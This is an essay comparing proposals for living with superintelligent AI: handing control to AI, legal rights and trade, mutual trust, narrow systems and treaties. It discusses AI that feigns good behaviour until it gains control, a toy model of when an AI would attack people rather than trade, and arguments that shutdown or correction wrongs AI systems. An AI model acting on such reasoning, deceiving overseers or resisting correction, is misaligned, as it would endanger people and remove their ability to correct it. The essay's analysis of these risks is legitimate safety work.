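Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that control stops being feasible once AI is capable enough. One of the main strategies is then to defer to AI almost completely, letting it do nearly all the work of building its successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. Redwood Research thinks this is safest with AI only slightly above the minimum capability required.

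*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* reports Daniel Kokotajlo's distinction between handing over decisions, where AI acts on its own, and handing over trust, where people rely on AI not to seriously harm them even though it could. A city can let AI run its traffic lights without trusting it much if engineers can switch it off. Letting an AI guard the only off switch takes a great deal of trust, even if the AI makes few decisions.

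People might also hand over decisions without realising it. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay, *Types of Handoff to AIs*, imagines a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI's briefings. The commenter suggests calling this "epistemic handoff", because the AI would control what the president knows.

Handing control to an AI is safer than continued human oversight only if the AI is both better at the work and more trustworthy than the people it replaces. Developers could test its ability by comparing its work with their own for several months. They could also train a version on data that excludes AI safety research from 2024 and see whether it rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is much harder to test, because an AI that wanted power would have every reason to behave well until it gained control.

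Another commenter on Kokotajlo's essay disputes the rule that people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AI. One reason to doubt the rule is that waiting can be dangerous too. Suppose keeping control carries a 1% chance of disaster in each generation, while handing over now carries a 20% chance that the AI is untrustworthy but no further risk if it is trustworthy. Anyone who cares only about avoiding disaster should then prefer the handover if they look more than 22 generations ahead.

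But the handover may become safer with time. If each generation of research cuts the handover's risk by a tenth, the best choice is to wait eight generations, which raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 84%. After that, waiting adds more risk than it removes.

Both results assume that risk ends at the handover. But the AI would still have to build successors, each as trustworthy as the last. If every step carried a constant chance of failure, the arrangement would eventually fail. Handover therefore replaces the need for permanent human control with a need for AI to keep its values permanently. If it fails, people no longer have the power to correct the mistake.

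### Whether companies already plan a handover

Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic already intend to give up much of their oversight. Both want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, while people read its reports and try to check that it is still on task. Piper describes a result in which hundreds of thousands of AI agents do two years' work in two weeks, and new reports arrive before anyone has finished the last. OpenAI has moved in this direction, with the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally growing a hundredfold in six months.

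This is strong evidence that the companies plan to automate research, but it doesn't show that they want AI to govern people. The two are connected, however, because AI that designed its own successors without effective supervision could determine the goals of every later system.

There is dispute over what the companies' staff and leaders want. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and that refusing to hand over control likewise becomes irrational once AI prevents disasters better than people do.

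The comparison leaves out an important difference. Self-driving cars can build up a record over millions of trips, and a city can take them off the road if they prove dangerous, but nobody can build up a record of handing control to AI if the first handover is irreversible.

Anthropic told Mills that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei then called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He said that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

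Amodei distinguishes AI that governs from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* that Amodei considers letting AI govern a "terrible idea" and has mixed views about letting it complete tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea". The distinction is least clear in AI research, a task that could also decide who governs. Amodei says there may need to be limits on how autonomously AI is used to build the next AI systems.

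Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements. Mowshowitz complains that most companies know a handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer. The alternatives, other than not building superintelligent AI, seem to him either unstable or worse.

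Many people in the industry may expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. This belief could help bring a handover about, since people who consider it inevitable have little reason to work on alternatives.

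### Self-determination and consent

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even a handover that went well would be a loss, because people would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by AI was not a preferred outcome, but that it was better than everyone dying and there seemed to be no other option after superintelligence.

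Teslo's main example of a supporter of handover is Scott Alexander, who describes several versions of it. In the one he seems to favour, called "God", people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

Even if people knew for certain that an AI was benevolent, handing control to it would still raise the problem of consent. People alive at the time could approve the handover in a referendum, but people born later would have had no vote, and no future referendum could reverse the decision unless the AI allowed it.

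Supporters could make the handover revocable, so that AI would run most things but people could take back its authority whenever they chose. This would meet much of Teslo's objection. However, people would have to keep the practical ability to take authority back from an AI far more capable than themselves, which is still a form of permanent control, even if they rarely used it.

*What Success Might Look Like* describes how people might stay in charge of superintelligent AI permanently. Its fictional chief executive, Alice, cannot understand her company's research. Her AI assistant, Bob, prepares demonstrations of how the research will affect people, and she uses them to make decisions, much as a customer can judge a product without knowing how to make it. AI systems from another company question Bob about his plans. A human liaison officer also talks to him and gives him feedback, which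 he has been trained to value.

The essay concedes that the liaison officer could not catch Bob in a deliberate lie, and that other AI systems would have to. It also assumes that somebody has solved the main technical problems, that a global institution manages AI risks, and that nobody is planning a war. If everyone in Alice's position stopped making an effort, the system would eventually fail. The essay therefore offers an answer to people who consider handover inevitable, but that answer still requires permanent human effort.

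### Legal rights and trade

People might be able to live safely with AI they don't control if it had good reasons to cooperate. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who also co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, argue for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider an AI system whose goals conflict with people's. Current law lets people switch the system off or retrain it, and the system owns nothing it could lose, so it has a reason to attack first. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to act before it does. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other.

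Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI that wanted more computing power could then earn the money to buy it, and would lose all its future trade with humans if it attacked them. Small deals would also let each side learn whether the other keeps its promises.

A simple model shows when this would work. Suppose trade with people is worth one unit a year to an AI, and the AI values each year 5% less than the one before. All its future trade is then worth 20 units. A successful attack would bring 40 units, and a failed one would bring nothing. If an attack has a 30% chance of success, it is worth 12 units on average, so the AI prefers to trade. If the chance is 95%, an attack is worth 38 units, so the AI prefers to attack.

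Giving AI systems legal rights makes peace more valuable, but it also lets them accumulate wealth, which could improve their chances in a conflict. This bargain is most useful while humans and AI systems are roughly matched in power. It offers the least protection against a superintelligence, the kind of AI people most need protection from.

Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI that is a thousand times better than people at science but only ten times better at gardening gains by doing science and paying people to garden. But this shows only that trade is better for the AI than leaving people alone. If a person's work is worth $10 a day to the AI, and the land and energy that support the person would be worth $50 a day to it, the AI gains more by taking the land and energy.

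Horses had a comparative advantage too, but tractors and trucks made their work worth less than their upkeep. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960.

Supporters of AI rights can answer that AI systems would need secure property to trade with each other, so taking people's property might make every other AI worry about its own. This would help protect people if the law made it hard to treat them differently from AI systems. But colonial settlers often respected each other's property while taking land from the people who already lived there.

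A commenter on Casper's essay similarly thinks that a much more capable party can mostly ignore laws and contracts, so the outcome depends on its goals. In the commenter's view, states treat their citizens tolerably well because imperfect but working mechanisms constrain them. Animals have no such mechanisms to protect them, so their treatment depends almost entirely on what people happen to want. If the commenter is right, a lasting peace with superintelligence would require alignment after all.

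Deals could still be useful for a limited time. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, distinguishes removing an AI's opportunities to go rogue from making good behaviour more attractive to it, for example by offering deals. Removing those opportunities is difficult when a very capable AI may find strategies that no person would think of. A deal doesn't require people to foresee those strategies, but the AI has to believe that people will keep their side. Deals would strengthen the bridge that Christiano has in mind rather than permanently replace control.

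### Mutual trust

*Supertrust foundational alignment* (Mazzu, 2024) argues that trying to control superintelligence permanently would make it dangerous. In this view, an AI that learns that people plan to dominate it will come to see them as a threat, and current models already contain the beginnings of this distrust. Mazzu proposes building trust into AI from the start by representing it as the evolutionary child of human intelligence. People would use temporary controls, as parents do, and expect the AI to become independent.

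Later models could imitate Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which makes it plausible that training material affects how AI regards people. But imitating a character on request is far from deciding that humanity is an enemy. An AI might also resist people for reasons other than distrust. One with an unusual goal could trust them completely and still want the resources they use.

The comparison with parents also takes for granted much of what developers would have to achieve. Children inherit human emotions and depend on their parents for years, and most parents never face a child who could overpower all of humanity. An AI would have family feeling only if developers knew how to create it, and its successors would keep that feeling only if the AI knew how to pass it on. Under Mazzu's proposal, people would therefore have to trust AI permanently instead of controlling it permanently.

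Somebody would also have to decide when the AI was mature enough for the temporary controls to be removed. If people removed them too early, they would have no reliable way of restoring them.

### Never building general superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman wants Microsoft to avoid the problem by building what he calls humanist superintelligence, which would tend towards systems for particular domains, with limits on their autonomy. His examples are medicine, clean energy and personal AI companions. He expects such systems to be easier to align and contain because each would have a narrower job.

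Medicine offers some evidence that specialised AI can be useful. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO reached 85% on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where human doctors reach about 20% at most. But when Microsoft introduced the system in 2025, it worked by coordinating general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's. A company can therefore sell a specialised product and still depend on others to develop the general AI it uses.

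The boundaries between domains are also hard to enforce. A system that was superhuman only at AI research could design a general superintelligence, so a workable rule would have to cover what a system could help create as well as what it did directly.

Rules about how models behave would not keep them within narrow domains either. A developer could require its models to put human control first and always accept shutdown. These rules would support Suleyman's proposal, but a general superintelligence could follow them too.

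OpenAI has proposed a more flexible limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, signed in November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold.

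In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too strong, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a project if outsiders enforced it. But the strictness of a limit that can be loosened depends on who decides when to loosen it. If competing companies decide, each will have a reason to find its own evidence convincing.

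Suleyman acknowledges that developers of less safe systems might make faster progress, and he thinks preventing this would take coordination between companies and governments. If Microsoft alone held back, everyone would still be exposed to general superintelligence built by others. Treaties could restrain other developers, but the treaties would also have to last.

How long restraint is likely to last depends partly on how many violations inspectors catch. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody starts a forbidden project, and inspectors stop nine out of ten in time. The risk of a successful violation is then 0.5% a year, and restraint has an even chance of lasting about 140 years. If they stop 99 out of 100, that rises to about 1,400 years. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would tend to raise the risk again.

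This proposal has one important advantage over handover. People who discover a forbidden project early can shut it down, and if they later decide that the ban was a mistake, they can lift it. The drawback is that while the ban lasts, they go without whatever a safe superintelligence would have provided.

Restraint can also be temporary. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", or giving humanity the option to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. The essay criticises people who admit that survival might depend on restraint but don't prepare for it. Having this option doesn't commit anyone to a permanent ban, but it would have to be ready before the evidence arrived and constrain even developers who disagreed with that evidence.

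### If AI systems have interests of their own

If some AI systems can suffer, or have other interests that matter morally, the power to correct them or shut them down against their wishes begins to look like owning a person. Permanent control would extend that power to every successor, and AI systems could eventually far outnumber people. Nobody has established whether any AI has such interests, but a plan meant to last forever has to allow for the possibility.

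One reply is that developers could create AI that wants to serve. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends this in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), arguing that a robot which truly enjoys its work is not wronged by doing it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a conscious space probe whose designers made it delighted to dive into the sun for a little scientific data. They object despite its delight, because they think an AI with the moral standing of a person should be able to appreciate its own worth.

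Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument is a problem for corrigibility in particular. An AI that accepts any correction, even a change to its deepest values, may have no secure sense of its own interests. Developers would then have made it safe by removing the attitude that Schwitzgebel and Garza want to protect.

*What Success Might Look Like* suggests a compromise in which AI systems would have their own rights and responsibilities in society, but people would keep the final say over the AI's goals. AI systems would get this role partly because a powerful AI would not appreciate arbitrary treatment. Their rights would differ from human ones because, according to the essay, equal rights for something more competent than people would end badly.

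Control could also be less harsh than the objection suggests. Engineers can stop an AI, store a complete copy of it and start it again later, which is closer to putting someone to sleep than to killing them. A society could require good reasons for a shutdown, forbid cruelty and let independent bodies represent AI systems, while keeping the power to stop a dangerous one. Human laws restrain people in comparable ways, but citizens can usually help change those laws. AI systems under permanent control could not help change their own rules without weakening that control.

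None of this shows that people should release AI from control. If controlling an AI would wrong it and releasing it would endanger everyone else, the safest course is not to create it. The moral objection therefore gives some support to Suleyman's narrower systems, if they have no interests of their own. It also counts against the bridge, but less than it counts against permanent control, because a temporary wrong can end and people can try to make up for it.

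The table compares what each proposal would require.

| Proposal | What must hold | For how long | Whether people can undo an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control as a bridge | People control AI while institutions improve faster than new dangers appear | Control lasts until the institutions are ready; the institutions must then last indefinitely | Often, while people still have control |
| Handover to trustworthy AI | The AI is trustworthy and builds only trustworthy successors | Forever | Only if the AI allows it |
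| Coexistence through rights or trust | AI gains more from peace than from conflict, or continues to care about people | As long as AI could defeat people | Only while people can still defend themselves |
| No general superintelligence | Nobody builds one, anywhere | Forever, or until people know how to build one safely | Yes, if they discover a violation early enough |
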